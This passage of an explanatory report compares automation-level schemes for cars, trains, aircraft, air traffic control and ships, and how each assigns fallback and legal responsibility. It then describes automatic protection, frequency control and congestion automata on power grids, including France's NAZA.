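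SAE's classification still applies in this case because a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. But it assigns that role regardless of whether people can perform it for hours at a time. SAE recognises this problem elsewhere in the document and describes systems that monitor the user as a likely countermeasure to misuse and complacency, mainly at levels 2 and 3. How well these systems work depends on what they measure. City News Service reports that some cars used small pulls on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, and that reckless drivers hung objects on the wheel to imitate those pulls.

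Level 2 is also very common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites official figures that put such systems in 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles in China. A scale whose clearest boundary is between levels 3 and 4 therefore gives most drivers who use automation relatively little information beyond the fact that they are still driving.

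### Criticisms and alternatives

*Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021), another SAE International article, calls the classification "perpetually controversial". A common complaint is that level 2 covers too much. It includes both a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel and one that drives the length of a motorway with the driver's hands off the wheel.

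In 2023 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed an alternative with four categories: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. The four-hour motorway system would be "eyes on, hands off", so the driver would know from the label what to do. The scheme is less exact about fallback, because a driver can't tell from "eyes off" whether it's safe to fall asleep. Mobileye deals with this separately by expecting an eyes-off system to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. The company also sells products in these categories, so it isn't neutral about where to draw the lines.

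SAE's 2026 descriptions move in the same direction. Level 2, which used to have the short name "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". China has its own recommended national standard for grading driving automation, which 11 carmakers and suppliers helped to draft, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). The Chinese name for level 2 is "combined driving assistance", which makes the driver's continuing role fairly clear.

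City News Service reports that Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9" driving, which suggests that the car is nearly at level 3 and the driver nearly free to look away. SAE International rules out fractional levels because they blur the division of roles. A driver either has to supervise or doesn't, and can't tell from a fraction when to supervise.

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe make a broader criticism in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), arguing that the levels encourage people to see a ladder to full autonomy and to focus on the vehicle while ignoring the roads, maps, rules and people it depends on. For example, a driverless taxi may work because its company has mapped every street in a small area and keeps staff ready to help, but its level doesn't show this.

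SAE's text addresses both points, although it doesn't name the critics. SAE says the numbers don't rank the levels by merit, sophistication or order of deployment, and it requires the domain to be stated with the level. The first answer is only partly convincing, because each step up gives the machine another function or removes a limit, and SAE itself describes its changes to the German levels as providing "a step-wise progression". If SAE had wanted readers to see six unranked categories, it could have used names instead of numbers. The second answer is better, since a full description of the domain would show how small the taxi's area is. It still wouldn't show how often the company's remote staff help, because remote assistance doesn't affect the level.

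### How law turns roles into duties

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal. Level 3 means that a person should take over on request, but a court also needs to know who pays or faces prosecution if the car runs a red light. Lawmakers have to assign that legal responsibility.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does so without using the level numbers. Its central test is whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally while no individual controls it or monitors it with a view to immediate intervention. A feature that needs constant supervision fails this test, however well it steers. The four-hour motorway system therefore wouldn't qualify, and its user would have all the ordinary duties of a driver. For features that pass, the Act creates three roles.

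| Role in the UK Act | Who it is | Main responsibility | Nearest role in SAE's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | Ensures that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally | None |
| User-in-charge | The person in a position to drive while the feature is on | Takes over when the car issues a transition demand | Fallback-ready user, or a level 4 passenger in the driver's seat |
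| Licensed operator | The company running journeys with no user-in-charge | Detects and deals with problems during the journey | Dispatcher or remote assistant |

If an authorised car speeds while it's driving itself, the user-in-charge doesn't commit the speeding offence. The regulator can investigate and fine the authorised entity. The user-in-charge still has duties that don't depend on how the car is driving, such as having insurance. This immunity ends if the car issues a takeover demand and the user-in-charge doesn't take control within the time allowed.

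The Act is stricter than SAE about what happens when a person fails to respond to a request to take over. At level 3, SAE lets the manufacturer decide whether the car does anything. The Act requires a car that issues transition demands to be able to deal safely with a user who ignores them. This requirement closes the most worrying gap in level 3, though lawmakers and regulators elsewhere can set different rules.

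The main parts of the UK scheme are not yet operating. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027, and that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026.

China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. The UN's existing Regulation 157, which includes timing rules for handing control back to the driver, covers only automated lane keeping. The global regulation applies much more broadly, and the drafts that UN experts prepared put most of the duties on the manufacturer, which has to justify its safety claims and monitor its vehicles on the road. Approval doesn't make the regulation law everywhere, because members of the UN's 1998 vehicle agreement, including the United States and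 China, put global technical regulations into effect through their own national rules.

China uses the level numbers in law. It has issued a mandatory standard for level 2, which takes effect in January 2027, and another for levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Global Times, the latter standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. City News Service reports that carmakers used to avoid blame after crashes by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver hadn't paid attention. Under the new rules, they will bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4, and recorded vehicle data should help establish whether the person or the system was driving. A manufacturer's choice between levels 2 and 3 therefore partly determines its liability, so a cautious company may keep a very capable system at level 2.

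## How do rail, aviation and shipping grade automation?

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, long before SAE published its driving levels. IEC 62290, the international standard for automated urban railways, defines five Grades of Automation (GoA) based on which jobs still need staff. The table simplifies them slightly.

| Job | GoA 0 | GoA 1 | GoA 2 | GoA 3 | GoA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
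| Keeping trains apart and within speed limits | Driver | Driver, with automatic protection | System | System | System |
| Starting, and stopping at stations | Driver | Driver | System | System | System |
| Watching the track | Driver | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Closing the doors | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | System |
| Disruption and emergencies | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | System and control-centre staff |

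A tram that runs on sight through city streets is at GoA 0. On London's Victoria line, at GoA 2, the train runs itself from one station to the next, while a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and deals with anything that goes wrong. London's Docklands Light Railway is at GoA 3. Its trains have no driver, but an attendant on board works the doors and can drive in an emergency. The metros in Dubai and Vancouver run at GoA 4, with no staff needed on the train.

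GoA 3 falls between SAE's levels 3 and 4. A person has to be available to get the train moving again after a failure, as at level 3. But the train can brake to a stop without that person, as a level 4 car can. A stopped train is usually safe because the signalling keeps other trains away from it.

Automatic train protection keeps trains apart by calculating how far and how fast each train may go and applying the brakes if it exceeds either limit. A separate system, automatic train operation, drives the train. This division lets engineers concentrate their safety work on the protection system, provided that it covers every dangerous case. In 1993 an automated train in Osaka overran the end of its line and hit the buffers, injuring 217 people. The suspected cause was faulty relays in the operating equipment, which blocked the brake command.

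A railway chooses the grade of automation when it orders a line or a fleet of trains. The grade itself requires no proof that the equipment is dependable, so two GoA 4 lines can have very different evidence to support them. Other standards require that evidence. EN 50129, for example, requires a signalling supplier to explain in a safety case why its equipment is dependable enough.

### Closing off the track

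Unattended metros work largely because hardly anything else can get onto the track. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out people and vehicles, and many stations have screen doors along the platform edge. Usually one organisation runs all the trains through a single control system. At GoA 4 in the table, the system is responsible for watching the track. A closed line has very little to watch for, so engineers did not have to build a machine that could do this as well as a driver.

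This approach fails when something gets onto the track anyway. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the metro line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a driverless train was stopped nearby. The train then set off and hit the crane. Attendants had contacted the control centre, but staff there needed 20 seconds to apply the emergency brakes remotely, too long to prevent the collision. A driver who could see the crane would very probably not have set off.

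Main-line railways have level crossings, trespassers, animals and fallen trees, and their trains belong to many operators. They also run faster. A train travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A metro train at 80 kilometres an hour, braking at 1 metre per second squared, stops in about 250 metres. An intercity train at 160 kilometres an hour, braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, needs about 1,400 metres. A driver can rarely see that far along the track, so at full speed even a human driver often can't stop in time for an obstacle.

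If a machine watching a main line only has to match a human driver, the requirement at high speed is modest. But besides stopping for obstacles, drivers slow down when they see people near the line, notice damage and warn other trains. German standards bodies have started to document some of this. In 2025 they published one specification on human driving performance, for use in specifying AI for trains, and another on how to describe a railway's operational design domain. Metros largely didn't need a written description of the domain because the fence set its limits.

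Some railways operate between the grades. The Kashii Line in southern Japan uses an arrangement known as GoA 2.5, in which an attendant in the cab watches for obstacles and can make an emergency stop but does not drive. SAE rules out fractional levels, but GoA 2.5 is fairly precise, because it is GoA 3 with one job, watching the track, returned to a person. In Hamburg, a pilot project that began in 2021 runs automated trains on tracks shared with other traffic, but a driver stays on board when they carry passengers.

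Even at GoA 4, people are part of the fallback. In 2021 the control computer and its backup both failed on a driverless train in Kuala Lumpur. A driver sent to take the train to the depot drove it in the wrong direction and hit another train, injuring 213 people. The protection system didn't intervene because it could no longer detect the train after the computers failed. The grade accurately described the line's normal operation, but that day safety depended on a person driving by hand with no automatic protection.

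### How much authority does the pilot keep?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and much of their equipment, has published a concept paper with a scale of levels for systems that use machine learning. The second issue, from March 2024, gives guidance for levels 1 and 2.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorts incoming information or makes a prediction |
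| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts under the human's direction | Full: can check every decision and stop every action | Sets up the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial: can stop every action | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as a safeguard | Limited: can override after an alert | Fleet of drones with one supervisor |
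| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | None given |

EASA based the scale on the four task stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. As the level rises from 1A to 2A, the AI takes part in later stages. Above 2A, the AI is involved in all four, and the levels differ in how much authority the human keeps. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

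The difference between 2A and 2B is hard to observe in a cockpit. At both levels the pilot can stop any action. At 2A the pilot can also cross-check every decision, whereas at 2B the AI makes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence". A pilot who stops checking a 2A system because it has always been right is in much the same position as a pilot with a 2B system, but the system is still classed as 2A. SAE's levels have the same weakness, since someone who stops watching the road still counts as the driver under them.

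EASA's paper also leaves the boundary between levels 1 and 2A unclear. Suppose software suggests three routes, the pilot picks one and the software enters it into the flight computer. EASA puts the automatic execution of a human's decision at level 2A, but it says in a note that level 1 can include some automatic execution, which it calls irrelevant to the classification. Applicants in doubt should assume the higher level, so this tool would presumably be at 2A.

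The scale also leaves out most of the automation in an airliner, so its levels can't show how automated a flight is. A conventional autopilot can fly most of a journey and land the aircraft, yet it has no AI level because it contains no machine learning. A machine-learning tool that suggests a radio frequency does far less but is rated level 1B.

The company applying for approval assigns the level and has to justify it. If the system has several functions, the highest level among them applies to the whole system at all times. For example, an assistant that only suggests airports during the cruise but sets the flaps itself before landing would be at 2A throughout the flight. This is because EASA uses the level to decide how much evidence the applicant must provide. SAE grades each feature separately, which tells a driver more about what to do at a given moment.

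EASA also warns applicants against dividing a system into very small functions. A component that recognises runway markings in a camera image runs without supervision, so on its own it might look like level 3B. But if the complete system only displays a suggestion to the pilot, its level should reflect that.

A separate grade covers the consequences of failure. Airborne software and hardware have development assurance levels, which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components at levels A and B, and will set equivalent limits for air traffic control. A 1A display could be refused if pilots depend on it to land in fog, while a 2B system with a minor function might be accepted. Grading failure separately is a clear advantage over the driving levels, because an applicant can't use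 a low level of automation as evidence that a failure would be harmless.

The scheme has less detail about fallback. A human can intervene up to level 3A, but the definition of 3B removes the human without specifying a replacement. At lower levels, a human's presence doesn't guarantee an adequate fallback either. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

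### Aviation's unfinished rules

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assistance and human-AI teams, which correspond to levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA opened the first proposal to comments for three months, but in September 2026 Ryan reported that the agency had not yet published its responses or the second proposal (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

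Guidance for level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's summary for the Asia-Pacific authorities also includes a level 0, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision. The levels could therefore still change before they have any legal force.

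### Air traffic control

Europe's plan for modernising air traffic control, the European ATM Master Plan, grades automation on its own scale from 0 to 5. In the earlier example of two airliners on crossing routes, level 0 software prepares information about the conflict and the controller does the rest. At level 1, the software also offers possible solutions. At level 2, it proposes the best one and carries it out once the controller approves. At level 3, it chooses and acts by itself, while the controller supervises and can overrule it.

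At level 4, the software handles conflicts unsupervised within a set scope, such as light traffic in one block of airspace, and alerts the controller to take over if the situation goes beyond it. Level 5 has no controller. The six levels correspond closely to EASA's six, from 1A to 3B, but the numbers don't match those for cars. A level 4 air traffic system is closest to a level 3 car, because it sometimes needs a person to take over and a level 4 car never does.

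Planners use these levels to describe research and investment, so a level doesn't give permission to operate. An organisation must separately assess a new tool's safety before putting it into service. EASA notes that EU rules require air traffic service providers to account for the uncertainty in this assessment.

### Where is the crew, and who decides?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy for a review of its existing rules. The review began in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Its purpose was to identify the rules that assume a crew is on board, which helps explain why the degrees focus so much on where people are.

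| Degree | Where the people are | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On board | The crew, with some automated processes |
| 2 | On board and at a remote site | Remote operators, with a crew able to take over |
| 3 | At a remote site only | Remote operators |
| 4 | Not specified | The ship's own system |

From degree 1 to degree 3, people move off the ship but still make the decisions. The machine takes over the decisions only at degree 4. These two changes can happen independently, so some ships don't fit the scale well. A cargo ship might choose its own course across an ocean while a full crew maintains the engines and stands ready to take over. This ship would probably count as degree 1, along with ships that have much less automation.

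The degrees are also misleading about how capable a ship's automation has to be. If a degree 2 ship loses its satellite link, the crew can take the helm. A degree 3 ship has nobody on board, so it must be able to operate on its own until the link returns, even though a remote operator makes every decision in normal operation.

Trade publications still describe ships this way. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* lists crewed ships with automation, remotely controlled ships with or without a crew, and fully autonomous ships. The code itself, which IMO adopted in May 2026, takes a different approach.

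### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the text of the new code for maritime autonomous surface ships, known as the MASS Code. The code's definitions don't include the four degrees. Instead, the applicant has to describe the ship's modes of operation: which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each one, who supervises it and from where. These arrangements can change during a voyage. For example, a ship might cross the open sea under software control and enter port with a remote operator steering.

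This description is longer than a number but much more useful. It easily covers the cargo ship that chooses its own course with a crew on board, listing navigation as autonomous and engine maintenance as the crew's job. The code also divides control into the same four stages as EASA does.

The code has two kinds of operating limit. Each autonomous or remotely operated function has an operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope. For example, if the software that steers around other ships is designed for waves of up to 4 metres and the waves reach 5, the software is outside its domain. But if a remote operator can steer safely in those conditions, the ship is still within its envelope, and the code calls this a degraded state.

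If the satellite link then fails as well, nobody can steer and the ship leaves its envelope. It must enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, perhaps turning into the waves at low speed. If it can't maintain that state either, the operators use a contingency plan, such as sending a tug. IMO requires the fallback to be testable, and the risk assessment may require more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time. The driving levels specify much less about what happens when a fallback fails.

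The requirements for human control are harder to reconcile with this. Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation. The crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Taken literally, this is impossible when the link to an uncrewed ship has failed, which is when the ship needs its fallback state. The code also allows people "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control but doesn't specify how long. Level 6 of the ten-level scale doesn't specify a length of time either.

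The ship's flag state, the country that registers it, is responsible for approval. The applicant submits a description of how the ship will operate and a risk assessment. After simulations and tests of individual systems, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate for full-scale trials in a stated area and period. The ship must meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. After final approval, surveyors inspect the ship every year, and each remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it controls.

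Approval also depends on the operators' workload. IMO notes that if a flag state approves a remote centre's operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, the state may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Even if the first ship and its software are unchanged, the operators would have less attention to give it.

The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but isn't mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group should start planning in December for a period of gaining experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The approval process is thorough as written, but there has been very little time to see how flag states apply it.

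### Which features would suit a power grid?

| Scheme | What it grades | Fallback | Who assigns the level | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE driving levels | Who does each part of the driving, and whether the domain is limited | A person up to level 3, the system at levels 4 and 5 | Manufacturer | None for the level itself |
| Rail Grades of Automation | Which jobs need staff on the train | Driver or attendant up to GoA 3; system and control-centre staff at GoA 4 | Railway that orders the line or trains | Safety case under separate standards |
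| EASA's AI levels | Stage of the task, then the human's authority | A person up to 3A, not specified at 3B | Applicant, with a justification | Depends on the AI level and the consequences of failure |
| European air traffic levels | Stage of the task, then the human's authority | Controller up to level 4, not specified at level 5 | Planners and developers | Separate safety assessment |
| IMO's degrees of autonomy | Where people are and who decides | Crew at degrees 1 and 2, not specified above | Nobody formally; IMO used them to review its rules | None |
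| IMO's MASS Code | No single grade; describes each function | Predefined states, with a human master responsible | Applicant describes, flag state approves | Risk assessment, simulation, trials and surveys |

Rail is probably the closest model for a power grid, because both are fixed networks whose owners can adapt the surroundings to suit automation. A grid's owner can't keep out storms or control what every customer switches on. But it can limit which equipment a controller can operate and, as railways do, keep protection separate from the software that runs everyday operations.

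A list of functions would also transfer well to power grids. A control room could record who watches the voltage, who chooses a response and who operates the switch, as a railway records who closes the doors. It could also follow the MASS Code and record who supervises each function and from where. EASA's separate grade for the consequences of failure would be useful too, because software that only displays information can still cause a serious mistake if operators depend on it.

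A system operator would learn very little from the location of the crew. Most substations have no permanent staff, and operators have run them remotely from control rooms for decades. A typical transmission grid would be at degree 3 on IMO's scale whether its operators used modern AI or 1980s software.

Stopping is a workable fallback for a car or train, but it doesn't suit a power grid either, because a grid has to keep supplying power and its operator is trying to avoid a shutdown. The MASS Code's series of fallback states is a better starting point for grids, since a ship in a storm may also have to keep running in a reduced condition.

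Grid operators could also adopt the code's approach to changes in workload. If a control room takes on a neighbouring network or another thousand batteries, supervisors have more to watch, even if each controller has the same authority as before. An approval that assumed the old workload would need review.

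## Which parts of a power grid already act without a human?

Automatic equipment already disconnects faulty lines, adjusts the output of power stations, holds voltages steady and, in an emergency, cuts off customers. Engineers decide in advance what each device may do, and nobody approves the individual actions. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between companies and countries.

| Function | Trigger | Permitted action | Speed | Who can disable it |
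|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Current and voltage that look like a fault | Open particular circuit breakers | About 0.1 seconds, longer for backup | Protection engineers, with the control room's agreement |
| Primary frequency control | Frequency off target | Change one generator's or battery's output | Up to 30 seconds | Plant staff, with the system operator's agreement |
| Secondary frequency control | Imbalance in one operator's area | Send new targets to power stations | New targets every few seconds, full effect in minutes | Control-room operator |
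| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a fixed threshold | Disconnect a chosen block of customers | A few tenths of a second | Engineers, in advance; nobody during the event |
| Automatic voltage control | Voltage off target | Adjust a generator or transformer | Under a second for generators, 30 seconds or more for transformers | Plant staff or control-room operator |
| Remedial action scheme | A listed event, such as the loss of a line | Trip a generator, disconnect customers or switch a line | From about 0.1 seconds to a few seconds | Control-room operator |
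| Fault location, isolation and service restoration | A breaker opens on a distribution line and stays open | Open and close switches on that line and its neighbours | Up to a few minutes | Control-room operator |

### Protection relays

A common type, the distance relay, sits at one end of a line and continuously divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance, which falls sharply during a short circuit. Suppose a 100-kilometre line on a 400-kilovolt network has an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, or 30 ohms in total. When the line carries 1,000 amperes in normal operation, the relay measures about 230 ohms. A short circuit halfway along leaves only 50 kilometres of line between the relay and the fault, so the relay measures about 15 ohms. The relay might be set to open the breaker at once when the impedance is below 24 ohms, which covers faults on the nearest 80 kilometres.

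Engineers leave out the last 20 kilometres because a small measuring error there could make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. For more distant faults, the relay waits a few tenths of a second to give closer relays time to act. The relay measures only impedance, so a very heavy flow at low voltage can look like a distant short circuit. Relays that tripped for this reason helped spread the North American blackout of August 2003.

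Control-room operators can't stop a breaker from tripping, though they can close it afterwards. Many lines have equipment that tries to close the breaker automatically within a second or so, because a fault caused by lightning usually disappears once the current stops.

### Balancing supply and demand

In primary frequency control, each participating generator measures the grid's frequency locally and changes its output in proportion to how far the frequency is from its target value. With a typical setting, a 500-megawatt generator adds 20 megawatts when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. The frequency is practically the same everywhere on the grid, so thousands of generators can correct it together without communicating.

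Batteries now cover 40 to 50 per cent of France's need for primary reserve, according to RTE (2025), the country's transmission system operator. Ten years earlier, conventional power stations had to hold back some of their capacity for this purpose. Like the power stations they replaced, the batteries have authority only to change their own output within an agreed range.

Secondary control has to work out whose power stations should make up a loss. Each system operator's controller calculates an area control error (ACE):

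$$\text{ACE} = (P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) + K(f - f_0)$$

Here $P$ is the area's net exports, $f - f_0$ is the frequency error and $K$ is the primary response expected from the area's own machines. In the earlier example, losing a 1,000-megawatt power station lowered the frequency by 67 millihertz. Suppose $K$ is 3 megawatts per millihertz in both the area with the failure and the one next door. The neighbour's machines add 200 megawatts, which flow out as unscheduled exports. Its ACE is 200 − 200, or zero, so its controller does nothing. In the area with the failure, local machines also add 200 megawatts, and unscheduled imports supply the other 800. The ACE there is −800 − 200, or −1,000, so the controller raises output by the amount lost.

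A control-room operator can suspend this controller and direct the power stations by hand, for instance if a broken meter is giving it false export figures.

If the reserves aren't enough, under-frequency load shedding is the last automatic defence. The rate at which frequency falls, before any reserves respond, is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the shortage and $E$ is the energy stored in the rotating machines. Imagine that a region with 10,000 megawatts of demand breaks away from the rest of the grid and is 1,500 megawatts short. With 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, its frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in about 1.3 seconds. With half the stored energy, it takes less than 0.7 seconds. An RTE representative told a French parliamentary inquiry, in a record published by the Assemblée nationale, that the company has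 four seconds to avoid a blackout.

Relays in substations respond by disconnecting blocks of customers. In Continental Europe, the first compulsory step is at 49 hertz and the last is at 48, by which point the relays should have disconnected roughly 45 per cent of demand. If each step in the example removes 500 megawatts, three steps close the gap. The relays cannot detect whether a block is still consuming more power than it produces. On a sunny day, a neighbourhood with many solar panels may be exporting power, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. A rule that was sound when engineers set it can therefore become harmful even though the relay works as designed.

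### Holding the voltage

Every large generator has a regulator that controls its voltage by changing the current in the rotor windings. Transformers respond more slowly, using a motorised switch called a tap changer. The switch adjusts the number of turns in the winding, usually in steps of one or two per cent, after the voltage has been outside its band for perhaps 30 seconds. The delay prevents the switch from moving at every brief dip.

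Tap changers can make an emergency worse. When a grid loses an important line, the voltage sags and many appliances draw less power, which relieves the remaining lines. The tap changers then restore the customers' voltage, and demand recovers. The remaining lines carry more current, so the transmission voltage falls further. If this continues, the voltage can collapse even though every transformer is working as designed. Control-room operators can block the tap changers to prevent this. High voltage is also dangerous, and it caused generators to disconnect in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

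### Responses to particular events

A remedial action scheme, also called a special protection scheme, responds to an event that engineers have studied in advance. Suppose a power station has three 500-megawatt generators and two lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts. Under N-1 security, the station would normally have to stay at 1,000 megawatts, but a scheme can let it run at 1,500. If one line opens, a signal from its breaker makes the scheme trip one generator, and the other line carries the remaining 1,000 megawatts. The control-room operator usually arms the scheme only when the station's output is high enough to need it.

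Such schemes often depend on fast communication. OPECST's *Audition publique sur l’avenir des réseaux électriques* (2025), the record of a hearing at the French parliament's science and technology office, includes an example from Enedis, the country's main distribution system operator. Enedis is working with telecoms companies on 5G links that would disconnect generators in under 80 milliseconds, because the optical fibre it uses now is expensive. Other designs need no communication network. A thesis by Otomega describes controllers that coordinate only through the voltage each one measures, which changes when the others act.

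Engineers normally review and test each scheme before it enters service, because it could leave a line overloaded by failing to act or disconnect a healthy generator by acting without cause.

Fault location, isolation and service restoration works on distribution networks and has more time to act. It automates a job that crews used to do by driving along the line. Suppose a line from a substation has four sections in a row, each with 500 customers, and a tree falls on the second. The breaker at the substation opens and all 2,000 customers lose power. A sensor at the start of the second section has registered a very large current, but the sensor at the start of the third hasn't, so the fault must lie between them.

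The software opens the switches at both ends of the second section and closes the substation breaker, which restores power to the first section. It then checks whether a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity for the third and fourth sections. If so, it closes a switch that joins the two lines, and 1,500 of the 2,000 customers have power again.

Some companies let the software operate the switches, while others have it propose a plan for a control-room operator to approve. Even where it acts alone, the control room turns it off when crews are working on the line, because it could energise a wire that somebody is touching.

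### France's zonal automata

RTE's Nouvel Automate de Zone Adaptatif (NAZA) has a much harder task than a relay. It controls congestion on 63- and 90-kilovolt lines that collect power from wind and solar farms. Since its 2019 network plan, RTE has not built enough lines to carry all renewable output at every moment, because the highest peaks are rare. Instead, it sometimes orders the farms to produce less (curtailment), and their owners receive compensation.

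*How system operators can set up a roadmap to boost renewable hosting* (2024), by Artelys, a software company that worked on NAZA, illustrates why the timing of curtailment matters. A wind farm can produce 100 megawatts and has two lines to the rest of the grid, each able to carry 50. With preventive curtailment, the farm has to stay at 50 megawatts in case a line fails. An automaton lets it produce 100 and cuts it to 50 only if a line fails.

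After a failure, though, the surviving line is overloaded until the farm responds. The controller relies on the line heating up slowly. *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (2018) describes a simulated year in one 90-kilovolt zone in western France, with the wind capacity projected for 2020. The flow across the zone averaged about 35 megawatts and peaked at 83. In summer, the main lines could carry 70 megawatts permanently and had emergency ratings of 81 and 101. At the peak, a controller would have had a short time to cut the flow by 13 megawatts.

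It also has to choose which farms to curtail. Suppose each megawatt curtailed at farm A takes 0.9 megawatts off the overloaded line, while at farm B it takes off only 0.5 because half of B's power flows another way. Removing 13 megawatts requires about 14 megawatts of curtailment at A or 26 at B. With many farms and lines, the controller has to solve an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is

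$$\min \sum_g u_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_\ell - \sum_g s_{\ell g}\,u_g \le F_\ell^{\max} \ \text{for every line } \ell$$

where $u_g$ is the curtailment at farm $g$, $F_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, $F_\ell^{\max}$ is its limit and $s_{\ell g}$ is the effect of the farm on the line.

According to Artelys, every 10 seconds the software takes measurements from the zone, fits them to a model of the network, solves the optimisation and issues its decisions. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, calls this method model predictive control. Such a controller calculates a series of orders for the next few steps, sends only the first, and then recalculates from new measurements. If a wind farm responds less than expected, the controller detects this in the next measurements and can order a further cut. Kirschen (2017) gives a general reason for working in closed loop,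 which is that a full optimisation takes time and models of the grid are inaccurate.

RTE approached this design in stages. Panciatici, in *(R)evolution of Power Systems*, planned to start with a conservative version that did not use forecasts and eventually move to predictive control. His version would use weather sensors to work out how much power the lines could carry, since wind cools them, and would try switching lines before curtailing any wind power. Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, simulated a predictive controller that could also use batteries.

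NAZA's authority is limited by place and by type of action. Each automaton controls about ten substations, according to Parisot. Artelys says around 100, but Parisot works for RTE and is probably the better source. Substation protection operates below the automaton, acts in milliseconds and remains the last resort. The control centre above the automaton works minutes to days ahead, takes preventive action and sets the targets that the automaton follows. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an earlier RTE design with a similar division. The local controller in that design sends orders every five seconds but has no forecast, and a higher-level scheduler does the N-1 analysis.

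Unlike a distance relay, NAZA needs a working communication network. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (2026) explains that the controllers read data and send orders through RTE's existing remote-control network. To check whether that network was suitable, the project's engineers built two simulation platforms that combine the electrical grid, the communication network and the controller.

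Eight automata were in service at the end of 2023 and 18 a year later, and RTE (2026) says it is adding 10 to 15 a year. They operate real equipment, though still in a small number of zones. France aims to keep curtailment caused by the size of the network at or below 0.3 per cent of renewable output. RTE estimates that this curtailment was 0.08 to 0.16 per cent in 2022, 0.31 per cent in 2023 and 0.52 to 0.66 per cent in 2024.

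These figures are not enough to tell whether the automata work, because there is no figure for what curtailment would have been without them. Many new wind and solar farms also connected over the same period, and RTE had deliberately built less network for them. RTE's deputy director of research told the OPECST hearing that software automation had already saved €1.5 billion, and Artelys cites an RTE estimate of €700 million a year over ten years for NAZA. Both figures depend on assumptions about what RTE would otherwise have built or curtailed.

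RTE's *Orientations stratégiques de la R&D 2025-2028* (2025) describes a future control architecture with more automation distributed around the grid, partly to handle unexpected events at very short time scales.

### Where AI stands in 2025 and 2026

NAZA follows a model and an objective that engineers wrote down, whereas machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data. The machine-learning systems now in daily use on power grids mostly make forecasts. Enedis told the OPECST hearing that it runs about fifteen AI applications every day to predict generation and consumption and to plan investment. One identifies old cables that need replacing, and another looks for cracked insulators and other damage in photographs from drones and helicopters, but none of these tasks involves operating a switch.

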